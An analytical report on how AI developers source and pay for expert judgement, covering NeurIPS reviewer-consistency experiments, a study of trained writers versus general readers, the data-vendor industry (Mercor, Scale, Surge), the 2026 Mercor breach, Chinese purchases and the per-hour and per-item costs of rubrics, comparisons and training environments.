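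Reviewers disagree a lot about finished papers, even though they can see the results. NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, under programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence, the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. In 2021 they differed on 203 of 882, or 23.0 per cent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

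The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77 per cent of papers in 2021, compared with GDPval's 71 per cent. But NeurIPS rejects most papers, so two committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rates would have agreed on about 65 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.35 in 2021 and 0.33 in 2014. The 2021 figures also count as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees agreed on 73.4 per cent.

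In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for a talk or other special prominence and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They agreed more about rejections, and a paper rejected by one committee had about a 15 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

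Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in the 2014 scores. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the chairs corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. More reviewers per paper would help, though each additional one would help less.

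Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with citations. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers. They concluded that reviewers had been better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The difference may partly come from selection, since accepted papers all had fairly high scores and so varied less. Still, one rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

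NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but its reviewing did not become noticeably less consistent. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, reaches a similar conclusion about ICLR. Using a statistical model of the public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025, Huang estimates that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend over time. One version of the model somewhat understated the disagreement that NeurIPS had measured directly.

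### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Experts may not want the same thing from prose as the people who will read it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. The researchers later fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors, training a separate copy of the model further on each one's complete works.

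Readers then saw an unlabeled pair of excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI, and picked the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who did not judge their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so a number above 1 favours the AI. Among the MFA-trained readers, the ratio for writing quality was 0.13 before fine-tuning and 1.87 after it. Because readers chose between two excerpts, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 1.87 therefore means that they chose the AI excerpt 58 per cent of the time, rather than the 65 per cent that ordinary odds of 1.87 would give. The table converts all the ratios to percentages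 and adds kappa within each group of readers.

| Readers and question | Chose AI, prompted only | Chose AI, fine-tuned | Kappa, prompted only | Kappa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, writing quality | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| MFA-trained, closeness to style | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General, writing quality | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| General, closeness to style | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

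Before fine-tuning, the trained writers preferred the human prose, and the general readers leaned towards the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's. The trained writers had also written the human excerpts, but their choice of the AI's imitations over their colleagues' work counts against the idea that they favoured their own circle.

Clichés seem to explain part of the change. The trained writers favoured text less when an AI detector rated it as more machine-like. The density of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. The general readers didn't mind machine-like text in either round.

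The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Training may improve people's judgement, or writing programmes may teach a particular taste. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't show which explanation is right. A literary magazine might reasonably trust the trained writers either way, but their first-round judgements would have misled a company that wants its chatbot's stories to please the public. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's.

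The excerpts were short, and the human writers were imitating someone else's style, so the results don't show how readers would compare whole novels.

### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree because someone has made an error or lacks context, or because they have different standards. Those paying for their judgement can reduce errors and supply context by hiring better graders and writing clearer instructions, but this doesn't make the experts' standards the same.

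An error is a mistake graders would admit if someone pointed it out. In some of the split decisions at NeurIPS, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. More time and a second reader both help reduce errors.

Context is missing when a grader could not have known something that mattered. The people who reviewed research proposals didn't have the results, and more careful reviewing would not have revealed them. Supplying the missing context sometimes takes less than 103 hours of work. GDPval's graders thought about 8 per cent of the published tasks gave too little instruction, and a few more sentences from the task's author might have made clear what the client wanted.

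Two graders who have read carefully and know the same facts can still disagree because their standards differ. In GDPval, Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A grader who cares most about appearance could therefore pick a different winner from one who cares most about accuracy, without either being mistaken.

The clearest evidence comes from a survey at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, in which co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about their relative merits roughly a third of the time. Co-authors know their work better than any reviewer does, so missing context is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

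*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compares the figures that professional analysts use to value companies. Pairs of analysts were within a set tolerance of each other 66 per cent of the time on the risk-free interest rate, which they can largely read off the market. On the cost of capital, which involves several judgements about the company, they were that close only 13 per cent of the time. Tripling the tolerance raised this to 56 per cent, so many of the differences were moderate. Some could still be errors, but errors alone wouldn't obviously make agreement fall as the figures depend more on judgement.

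One way to separate the causes of disagreement is to show graders each other's reasons and see who changes their mind. NeurIPS did something like this in 2021. When two committees reached different decisions on the same paper, it let the senior reviewers responsible read the other committee's discussion. In 48 per cent of the responses, they said the paper had been borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own committee, and in 7 per cent they thought the other had been right. People are reluctant to admit mistakes, and those who replied may have been the more careful reviewers, so the true share of errors is probably higher than 7 per cent. Even so, it would have to be much higher to explain most of the disagreement.

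Training together doesn't always make graders agree. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how well people handled conflict and managed projects in recorded conversations. After several rounds of training to apply the scale in the same way, their agreement (kappa) was still between 0.45 and 0.64.

A company can get graders to agree more by setting the standard itself. If the instructions say that accuracy counts for more than appearance, graders who care about how slides look will mark accordingly, and their verdicts will match their colleagues'. But those graders, and customers who share their preferences, will still care about appearance. The near-perfect agreement on pass-or-fail criteria comes partly from this effect, because whoever wrote the criteria had already decided what mattered.

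Averaging the judgments of trained writers and general readers still requires choosing how much weight to give each group. In the first round of the prose study, an equal mix of the two would have picked the AI's writing about 42 per cent of the time. With nine general readers for every trained writer, the AI would have won with about 54 per cent.

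## How do AI companies find and contract experts?

An AI company may need trained writers to judge its model's stories one month and tax lawyers or organic chemists the next. The leading AI companies leave much of this recruiting to data vendors. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each of these companies spent roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, which includes simpler work as well as expert work. Companies also employ experts, contract with them directly, offer prizes for good submissions, and buy records that people produce in their ordinary jobs.

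### What each arrangement buys

Several vendors started out in recruitment. Turing matched programmers with employers, Handshake ran a job site for students, and micro1 had an AI interviewer called Zara before it moved into training data, according to Contrary Research's profiles for investors. Mercor's founders began in 2023 by pairing Indian developers with American start-ups over WhatsApp. Scale AI and Surge AI started in data labelling, and Invisible Technologies managed outsourced work for other businesses. Their services now overlap heavily. A buyer can have a group of experts work in its own software and message its staff on Slack, or leave everything to the vendor and receive a finished dataset.

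A company that employs experts directly has to pay them even in quiet weeks, but it can move them to another task the same day, and no outside firm sees their work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employed people it called AI tutors. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 of them, mostly generalists, while promising a tenfold increase in specialists. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, teams may label data while they wait for their turn on the chips, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Vendors have also begun to hire experts as staff. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Handshake employs about 800 experts full-time.

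Some AI companies contract with professionals directly. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes two platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, which recruit teachers, engineers, architects and others for tasks that pay 100 to 500 yuan each (roughly $14 to $70) and can take hours. In the United States, Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* mentions an effort led by OpenAI to hire former investment bankers. A direct contract avoids the vendor's mark-up, but the company has to find, vet and pay each person itself. That makes more sense when it needs many people from one profession than when it needs a few from each of many specialities.

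In an open call, the organisers publish the task and pay only for the entries they choose. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, got its questions this way. The organisers can't control who enters, and rival companies can see what the organisers are looking for.

Licensed records are the newest of these purchases. Ooak, a Paris start-up, pays companies with 50 to 500 employees between $50,000 and $1 million per deal for emails, chats and project files, and turns these records into training environments. Shao (2026) describes the procedure in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*. The selling company first specifies which records Ooak may take. Ooak's software then replaces each person's name with a single substitute throughout the records, so that a decision can still be traced from an email to a project ticket. Ooak's staff look for remaining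 personal details, and the employer, rather than the employees who wrote the emails, approves the release after inspecting a sample.

Other vendors make similar offers. Mercor advertised for a start-up's technical head who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase", according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Humanlaya, a Chinese vendor, looks for the files of liquidated companies that had about 100 people at their peak. Old files show what employees did but often not why, so vendors still pay experts to write rubrics.

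Some arrangements fall in between. Hogle, a former banker who now has an air-conditioning firm with 14 employees, was already grading financial models for micro1. According to *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data*, micro1 then asked him to try unnamed AI models on his own invoices, credit applications and payroll, and to rank the models.

The table compares how the arrangements tend to work for the AI company, though a badly run vendor can be slower than a good in-house team.

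| Arrangement | Speed | Control | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Fast, since the vendor already has a pool | Shared with the vendor | Experts may not know the client, but the vendor does | Mark-up on pay, little between orders |
| Staff tutors | Slow to hire, quick to redirect | High | High | Salaries in busy and quiet weeks alike |
| Direct contract | Slow for the first expert in a field | High | Depends on each expert's discretion | No mark-up, but the company does the recruiting |
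| Open call | Depends on who responds | Low, limited to accepting or rejecting | Low | Prizes, plus the time to sort entries |
| Licensed records | Slow, because someone has to clean the files | None over how the work was done | Fairly high, if a broker stands between the parties | A large fee per archive |

### How Mercor recruits an expert

Experts who apply to Mercor start with its list of openings, which they can filter by pay, date and how well the job fits them. They then do a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which bases its questions on their résumé, asks follow-ups and assesses reasoning and clarity as well as knowledge. They can retake the interview up to three times. For some roles, applicants first do a written exercise similar to the job, such as judging a chatbot's reply against a rubric.

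Mercor had held more than 100,000 interviews by February 2025. At 20 minutes each, they would have taken one full-time human interviewer about 17 years. The results carry over to other suitable projects, so a physician who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to repeat it. But Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huxiu that finding the right people has become hard. For example, Mercor now wants programmers who know Python to also show that they can make a customer-management system work with other tools.

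An accepted applicant completes several steps before starting work. One outside firm verifies the person's identity and another runs a background check. The expert signs a work agreement and a second agreement that covers confidentiality and transfers the rights to whatever they produce. They then fill out a tax form and set up an account with a payment service. Contractors file their own taxes.

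Mercor then assigns the expert to a project, often without naming the client, as it did with the writer Katya. Other contractors review the finished items and may return them for changes. The work stops when the batch is complete or the client pauses the project. The expert then waits for another assignment, and the interview result stays on file.

### Thirty thousand people, a few hours each

Vendors' pools are much bigger than their workforces. Surge has a network of about a million annotators, Turing has more than three million developers, and Handshake has 18 million students and alumni, most of whom have presumably never evaluated a chatbot's answers. These figures can't be added together, because people can register with several vendors.

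Mercor's 30,000 professionals a week is a better guide, and its pay figures allow a rough estimate of their hours. In October 2025, according to Contrary Research, Mercor paid contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of $85 an hour:

$$\frac{1{,}500{,}000}{85} \approx 17{,}600 \text{ hours a day} \qquad\qquad \frac{17{,}600 \times 7}{30{,}000} \approx 4 \text{ hours per person per week}$$

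This equals the work of about 3,100 people on 40-hour weeks. The true figure could easily be twice as high. For instance, if the people who work the longest hours earn less than $85 an hour, the same money buys more hours, and Mercor has also grown since then. But most of its experts clearly don't do this full-time all year.

Some experts also work intensely for short periods, which the average doesn't show. According to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), Mercor brought in 256 bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers to build one set of simulated companies. They had nearly 13 years' experience on average, and each spent five to ten days on the project.

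### Why AI companies use vendors

Huxiu reports that clients send Mercor and its competitors requests with little warning, and that Mercor's staff sometimes go to live near a client to keep up. Anyone hired as staff for one batch of work would be idle until the next.

Some of the experts AI companies need are also rare. A company staffed mostly by engineers would struggle to find, for example, an interventional radiologist who also writes good rubrics, while Mercor has contractors in more than 45 countries. Even so, people in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and maintaining quality as projects grew, so a vendor's fee pays for supervision as much as for recruitment.

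The vendor also signs the contracts with workers and handles their payments. According to *Feeding the machine*, workers in California who claimed that they should have counted as employees sued the vendors Scale and Surge. This separation from the workers is useful to AI companies, whether or not it is why they outsource.

In return, the vendor learns a lot about its customers. An order for a particular kind of data can reveal where a company is trying to improve its model, so AI companies tell vendors as little as they can. "They share what we need to know," Ooak's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, told Shao. But a vendor has to know what the experts will be asked to do in order to find the right ones, and the large vendors take orders from several competing companies.

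A vendor can also sell the same material more than once. Dagher reports that a training environment costs four to five times as much if the vendor sells it exclusively to one buyer. AI companies can switch vendors, but not easily, since by one industry count four American companies have more than 75 per cent of the market.

### Meta buys half of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Scale had been working for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Meta, so Meta now owned nearly half of a company that knew the weaknesses of its competitors' models.

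OpenAI and Google both stopped working with Scale. Google had been its largest customer, and Reuters reported that rival AI companies feared leaks of their strategy and technology, according to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. The possibility of a leak was enough for them to leave, and other vendors were ready to take the orders.

Mercor and Surge were among those that gained. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, alleging that an employee had downloaded confidential documents about customers before joining Mercor. Meta used Mercor as well as Scale, and still had contracts with Mercor in spring 2026, when Mercor had its own crisis.

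### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. The intrusion began with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. Attackers had added malicious code to two of its versions a few days earlier.

Kannegieter writes that the stolen data allegedly included candidates' profiles, personal information, video interviews and source code. Much of this came from the recruitment process. A vendor that interviews people on video and collects their identity and tax details holds files that are valuable even to thieves with no interest in AI.

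The AI companies worried more about the work itself. The sellers allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. Whether that was a bargain depends on how many finished tasks and rubrics the files contained. Kannegieter stressed soon after the theft that outsiders didn't know that number, or how much the files revealed about the AI companies' training methods.

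Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly because of this second concern. Kannegieter names no other customer that did so. The pause seems to have lasted, since the July headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) said that the breach "cost it Meta". People whose data may have leaked began class-action lawsuits.

Other customers evidently kept buying. In July Mercor reported $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier, according to *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

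Scale lost two of its biggest customers without any known leak, while Mercor lost one after a large theft. One possible reason for the difference is that Mercor could repair its security, whereas Meta would go on owning its share of Scale. Another is that AI companies had fewer large vendors to turn to by 2026, having already left Scale.

### Chinese buyers and American vendors

Wu, Muldoon and Xia found in *Global data empires* (2025) that China and the United States relied largely on separate annotation industries. But Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI companies now spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data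 labelling in general, with no separate amount for expert work.

The Chinese sales attributed to particular vendors add up to only about 15 per cent of the estimated total. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter that summarises the Forbes report, says that about 2 per cent of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from China. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, so its Chinese sales would be around $25 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, has Chinese sales of at least $50 million. Surge and the others may account for the rest, or the estimate may be too high.

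Mercor's own figure is even lower, though the two percentages may refer to different periods. In December, after the founders of micro1 and Scale criticised its Chinese business, its chief executive said that Chinese customers brought in less than 1 per cent of revenue, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He also denied that Mercor was helping these customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

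American law hardly restricts these sales. The Justice Department limits sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule doesn't apply to data that isn't about individuals, which includes most rubrics and training environments. Dagher wants the rule extended, arguing that expert data is scarce and that the sellers would be easy to police because they have only a handful of customers. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest companies could afford to build their own expert networks.

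Congressman Michael McCaul warned the vendors to stop working for China if they want US government contracts, according to People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary. Scale had already backed out of a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national-security grounds. Chinese regulators are considering limits on training data leaving the country.

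Chinese AI companies also buy data within China, and more than they used to. ByteDance relied for years on data from its own apps. In August 2026 it moved buying and checking AI data into a department that ranks alongside Douyin, its video app, according to Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). A vendor told Huxiu that DeepSeek has created a post for buying data, and that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys from outside. The claim about Moonshot is hard to reconcile with that of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes Surge sold Moonshot training environments that did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking.

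The domestic vendors are young and highly valued. In September, UniPat, then less than a year old, was reportedly close to raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the round. Yet Huxiu puts the whole Chinese budget for core, high-end data at between a little over one billion and two billion yuan, or at most about $290 million. The Forbes estimate for American vendors alone is well above that. Both estimates can be right only if much of the money in the Forbes figure is spent on simpler data, or if Huxiu left out purchases abroad.

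The same article, published on 22 November, describes buyers becoming much stricter. In one example, vendors passed a 5-million-yuan order down through layers of subcontractors until the people at the bottom got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5 per cent of the items were carefully made, so a buyer who inspected just the first delivery would not have noticed that the rest were padding.

Chinese AI companies now test each vendor's data by ablation, which means training a model with and without the data and comparing the results. They permanently exclude vendors whose data doesn't help. The account relies heavily on unnamed insiders, so it is better evidence that such frauds occur than of how common they are. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all increased their outside purchases during 2026, so the buyers aren't necessarily spending less. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027,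 partly to win Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

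## What does expert judgement cost, by the hour and by the finished item?

In October 2026 recruiters offered attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. Most of the work pays far less. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median of $50 an hour for 3,262 rates that vendors were advertising on 5 December. The board covers transcription and simple labelling as well as expert work.

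The cost of a finished item depends on how long the expert takes as well as on the hourly rate. A physicist paid $170 an hour costs less per usable question than one paid $90 if she writes each question in a third of the time.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

AITraining.jobs checks vendors' public job pages every hour and calculates each vendor's median rate. The first five rows of the table show the lowest and highest vendor medians in each field, taken from its *The AI Training Rate Card* for 4 December 2026. Each of the other rows comes from a single advertisement on the same board.

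| Work | Where experts may live | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing (15 vendors) | Depends on the vendor | $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI |
| Law (11 vendors) | Depends on the vendor | $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO |
| Finance and accounting (17 vendors) | Depends on the vendor | $18 at Volga Partners to $180 at Surge |
| Software and IT (18 vendors) | Depends on the vendor | $30 at Rise Data Labs to $110 at IXO |
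| Testing models for unsafe behaviour | United States, sometimes elsewhere too | $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery |
| Business strategy | United States and Canada | $40–$120 at micro1 |
| Checking code by AI agents | 16 countries | Up to $100 at Sovrano AI |
| Geophysics | Most countries | $80–$90 at Mercor |
| Python programming | Brazil | $45–$80 at Anyone AI |

Pay varies widely between vendors, even among jobs open to people in the United States. In the category that combines law, medicine and finance, Surge's median is $300, which is 12.5 times Volga Partners' median of $24. In a typical category, the highest-paying vendor advertises 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one.

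These ratios probably exaggerate what an expert could gain by switching vendors. One category can include very different jobs, so one vendor may be hiring surgeons while another is hiring people to sort insurance forms. For jobs in English, vendor medians run from $12 to $160, so they almost certainly cover different kinds of work. The ratios also compare the highest- and lowest-paying of as many as 18 vendors, and some of the medians may rest on only a few advertisements. Still, a doctor who could pass the assessment at several vendors would be wise to compare their pay before joining one.

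The board earns a commission when people sign up through some of its links, so it has an incentive to make the work look attractive. But it also publishes the low rates, and it takes its figures from the vendors' own pages. The age of the advertisements can be a bigger problem. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) lists several jobs posted nine months earlier and one posted more than a year earlier. Of the 350 coding jobs on the page, 54 state no hourly rate.

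Nor is an advertised rate the same as earnings. Some Mercor contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months, as Fortune (2026) reports. A Financial Times profile by Staton says that Mercor pays about 30,000 experts a total of roughly $2 million a day, at an average of $95 an hour. If all of them worked in a typical week, the average pay would be:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000 \times 7}{30{,}000} \approx \$467 \text{ per person per week}$$

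Forty hours at $95 an hour would come to $3,800. The average doesn't show that some people earn a full-time income for a month and then nothing, and it excludes any hours contractors work unpaid.

### What moves a rate

Vendors usually have to compete with what experts could earn elsewhere, which probably explains most of the difference in pay between professions. The October advertisements offered physicists less than half as much as attorneys, even though far fewer people understand condensed matter physics than law. A physicist's alternative is often a university salary, while an experienced attorney can bill clients by the hour.

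Rare skills still raise pay. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants from early 2026, gives a median of $25 to $33 an hour for AI trainers of all kinds, and $100 or more at the top of the range. It calls expertise and skill one of the biggest factors. But the premium for a rare skill depends on demand, and a company that pays well for organic chemists may not need them two months later.

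Staton reports rates of up to $375 an hour for radiologists, who need years of training and a licence to practise. Licensing raises rates partly by limiting how many people can do the job. It also lets buyers quickly tell that a stranger on the internet is competent. And an AI company that wants to tell hospitals that physicians graded its model has to use physicians, even if well-read amateurs would give the same grades.

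Urgency can also raise rates, though this is harder to see in advertisements. Orders arrive in bursts, and a vendor that needs fifty tax lawyers by Monday can't wait for ones who would accept less. The buyer may also have reserved expensive chips for a training run, so a late batch of work could cost it more than a higher rate.

Rates also vary by country. When the rate card includes jobs in all countries, the largest gap between vendors grows from 12.5 times to 25 times, with Surge at $300 and Welo Data at $12. AITraining.jobs attributes part of this gap to the two vendors hiring in different countries. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimated the rate for hiring a scientist for the kind of question in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, at $100 an hour in the United States and, from freelance listings, about $40 to $50 in India.

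Yet some vendors pay about the same wherever the expert lives. The pay range for the Brazilian Python job in the table has a midpoint of $62.50 an hour, slightly above the $60 median for all coding jobs on the board. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* gives one maximum rate for 16 countries, including Argentina, Ukraine, Norway and the United States. In a listing on Inference Jobs' *AI Training Jobs in India*, xAI offered language tutors anywhere in the world $35 to $45 an hour.

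Where an expert lives may therefore affect which jobs they can apply for more than what a given job pays. Only 18 per cent of the jobs on AITraining.jobs are open worldwide. A Brazilian programmer who gets one of these may earn very good money by local standards, but can't apply for most of the other jobs on the site.

### From an hour to an accepted item

An accepted item is a finished judgement, question or task that has passed review. Its labour cost depends on the hourly rate, the time that people spend on it and how much of the work reviewers reject:

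$$C = \frac{r\,(h_w + h_r)}{a}$$

Here $C$ is the labour cost per accepted item, $r$ is the hourly rate, $h_w$ is the hours spent writing or grading, $h_r$ is the hours spent on review, and $a$ is the share of items accepted. If reviewers accept half the items, the buyer pays for two to get one. The formula assumes that writers and reviewers earn the same and that contractors get paid for rejected work, which isn't always true.

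For example, suppose that a company wants 1,000 preference comparisons of professional work. Three experts grade each comparison, a grading takes one hour, and the rate is $100:

$$1{,}000 \times 3 \times 1 \times \$100 = \$300{,}000$$

That is $300 per comparison before accounting for rejected work. An hour is realistic for long documents, since graders in OpenAI's GDPval test took slightly longer. If the company throws out a fifth of the comparisons because a grader was careless or the request was unclear, each remaining one costs $375. These figures exclude the vendor's mark-up.

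Using three graders per comparison is expensive. On the simple assumptions used earlier for GDPval, one expert picks the better piece of work about 82 per cent of the time, and a majority of three picks it about 92 per cent of the time. The second and third graders add $200,000 to the cost and correct about 100 verdicts, at roughly $2,000 each. For the same $300,000, the company could have bought 3,000 comparisons with one grader each, and about 2,460 of the verdicts would have been right.

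Which is the better purchase depends on the use. A training run can tolerate some wrong verdicts if they are roughly random, so it may gain more from the extra comparisons. A wrong answer in a benchmark that other companies will use for years keeps causing trouble, so paying $2,000 to remove one may be reasonable.

Rubrics cost more than comparisons because they take longer to write. If a rubric takes ten hours to write and two to review, and reviewers accept three in four, then at $100 an hour it costs:

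$$\frac{\$100 \times (10 + 2)}{0.75} = \$1{,}600$$

Reviewers often send an item back for changes rather than reject it. This raises the acceptance rate but adds hours of work, so a vendor can report accepting 95 per cent of its items and still have high costs.

The share accepted is also the easiest number in the formula to get wrong, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. Erol and colleagues ran into a similar problem with AI models. They calculate the expected cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. By this measure, a small model that guessed at random on GPQA's multiple-choice questions cost about a fiftieth of a cent per correct answer. The best real systems, with a human expert for the questions that the models couldn't answer affordably, cost about $8.

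The guesser looks cheap because the formula assigns no cost to wrong answers. A vendor with lax reviewers looks cheap for the same reason. Its contractors work quickly and nearly everything passes, so the cost per accepted item is very low. The buyer discovers the poor work later, if at all, when the model fails to improve. Paying experts per accepted task, as the vendor Hashlist does for coding work, moves the cost of rejected work from the buyer to the expert, but it doesn't make reviewers stricter.

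### What published projects have cost

Few AI companies publish what they pay for expert work, but academic projects sometimes do, and people who build training environments have talked about their prices. The amounts in the next table cover different things, so they can't be used to rank value for money.

| Work | Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA questions | 2024 | About $100 an hour | Pay for experts who wrote and checked questions |
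| GPQA answers | 2025 estimate | $58 per question | One expert answering one existing question |
| LLMEval-Fair questions | 2025 | $48,700 in total | Pay for 38 people who annotated and cleaned exam questions |
| LLMEval-Fair grading | 2025 | $10,000 in total | Pay for people who graded models' answers |
| Training task | January 2026 | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Price of an instruction with its grader |
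| Copy of a website | January 2026 | About $20,000 | Price of a simulated site for a model to practise on |
| Copy of a complex product | January 2026 | About $300,000 | Price of a close imitation of software such as Slack |

Erol and colleagues got the $58 for GPQA by multiplying the experts' $100 an hour by 35 minutes. But 35 minutes is how long skilled people from outside the field spent on a question with access to the web, and an expert might be quicker. The estimate also excludes the cost of writing a question, which presumably takes longer than answering one, and of having other experts check it.

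*LLMEval-Fair*, a Chinese test of academic knowledge, cost surprisingly little per question. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) kept 78,009 original questions, so the $48,700 works out at 62 cents each. Two people independently reviewed every question, which leaves about 31 cents per review. Even at $10 an hour, that would pay for less than two minutes of a reviewer's time.

The project cost so little because universities had already written the questions for their own exams. The annotators only had to remove questions with factual errors or irrelevant answers and tidy the rest. Many were graduate students, and the average payment was about $1,280 for work spread over one to two months. A language model then rewrote the questions into other forms, for example by turning a four-option multiple-choice question into four true-or-false questions. This brought the total to 228,604 questions and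 reduced the cost of human work to about 21 cents per question.

Old exam questions are good for testing a model's knowledge of law or medicine, but they are little help in judging whether it can draft a contract. They also become less useful as models improve. Nearly all the leading models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored close to 90 out of 100.

The price of a training task is much higher because somebody has to invent the task and build a grader that a model can't easily fool. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put it at $200 to $2,000. The rare $20,000 tasks involve especially complex software engineering. These are prices charged to AI companies, so unlike the academic figures they include the builder's profit and overheads as well as pay.

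Developers spent 40 hours or more on each task in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, which fits this range fairly well. Their time alone would cost at least $2,400 per task at $60 an hour, the median for coding jobs on AITraining.jobs, and at least $4,800 at the $120 an hour that recruiters advertised in October. Most training tasks are presumably less elaborate.

The cost of a simulated product is fixed, so a buyer can spread it over many tasks. A $300,000 imitation of Slack adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it supports 300 tasks, but $100 if it supports 3,000. Barber and Denain say a copy of an office program such as Excel might support hundreds of tasks. Programming environments often support just one task each, since setting up an existing project at a particular point in its history is fairly cheap.

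Contracts for environments and tasks are commonly worth six or seven figures a quarter. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies reported seeing contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a contract of that size would buy 150 to 2,500 tasks, if the buyer needed no expensive simulations.

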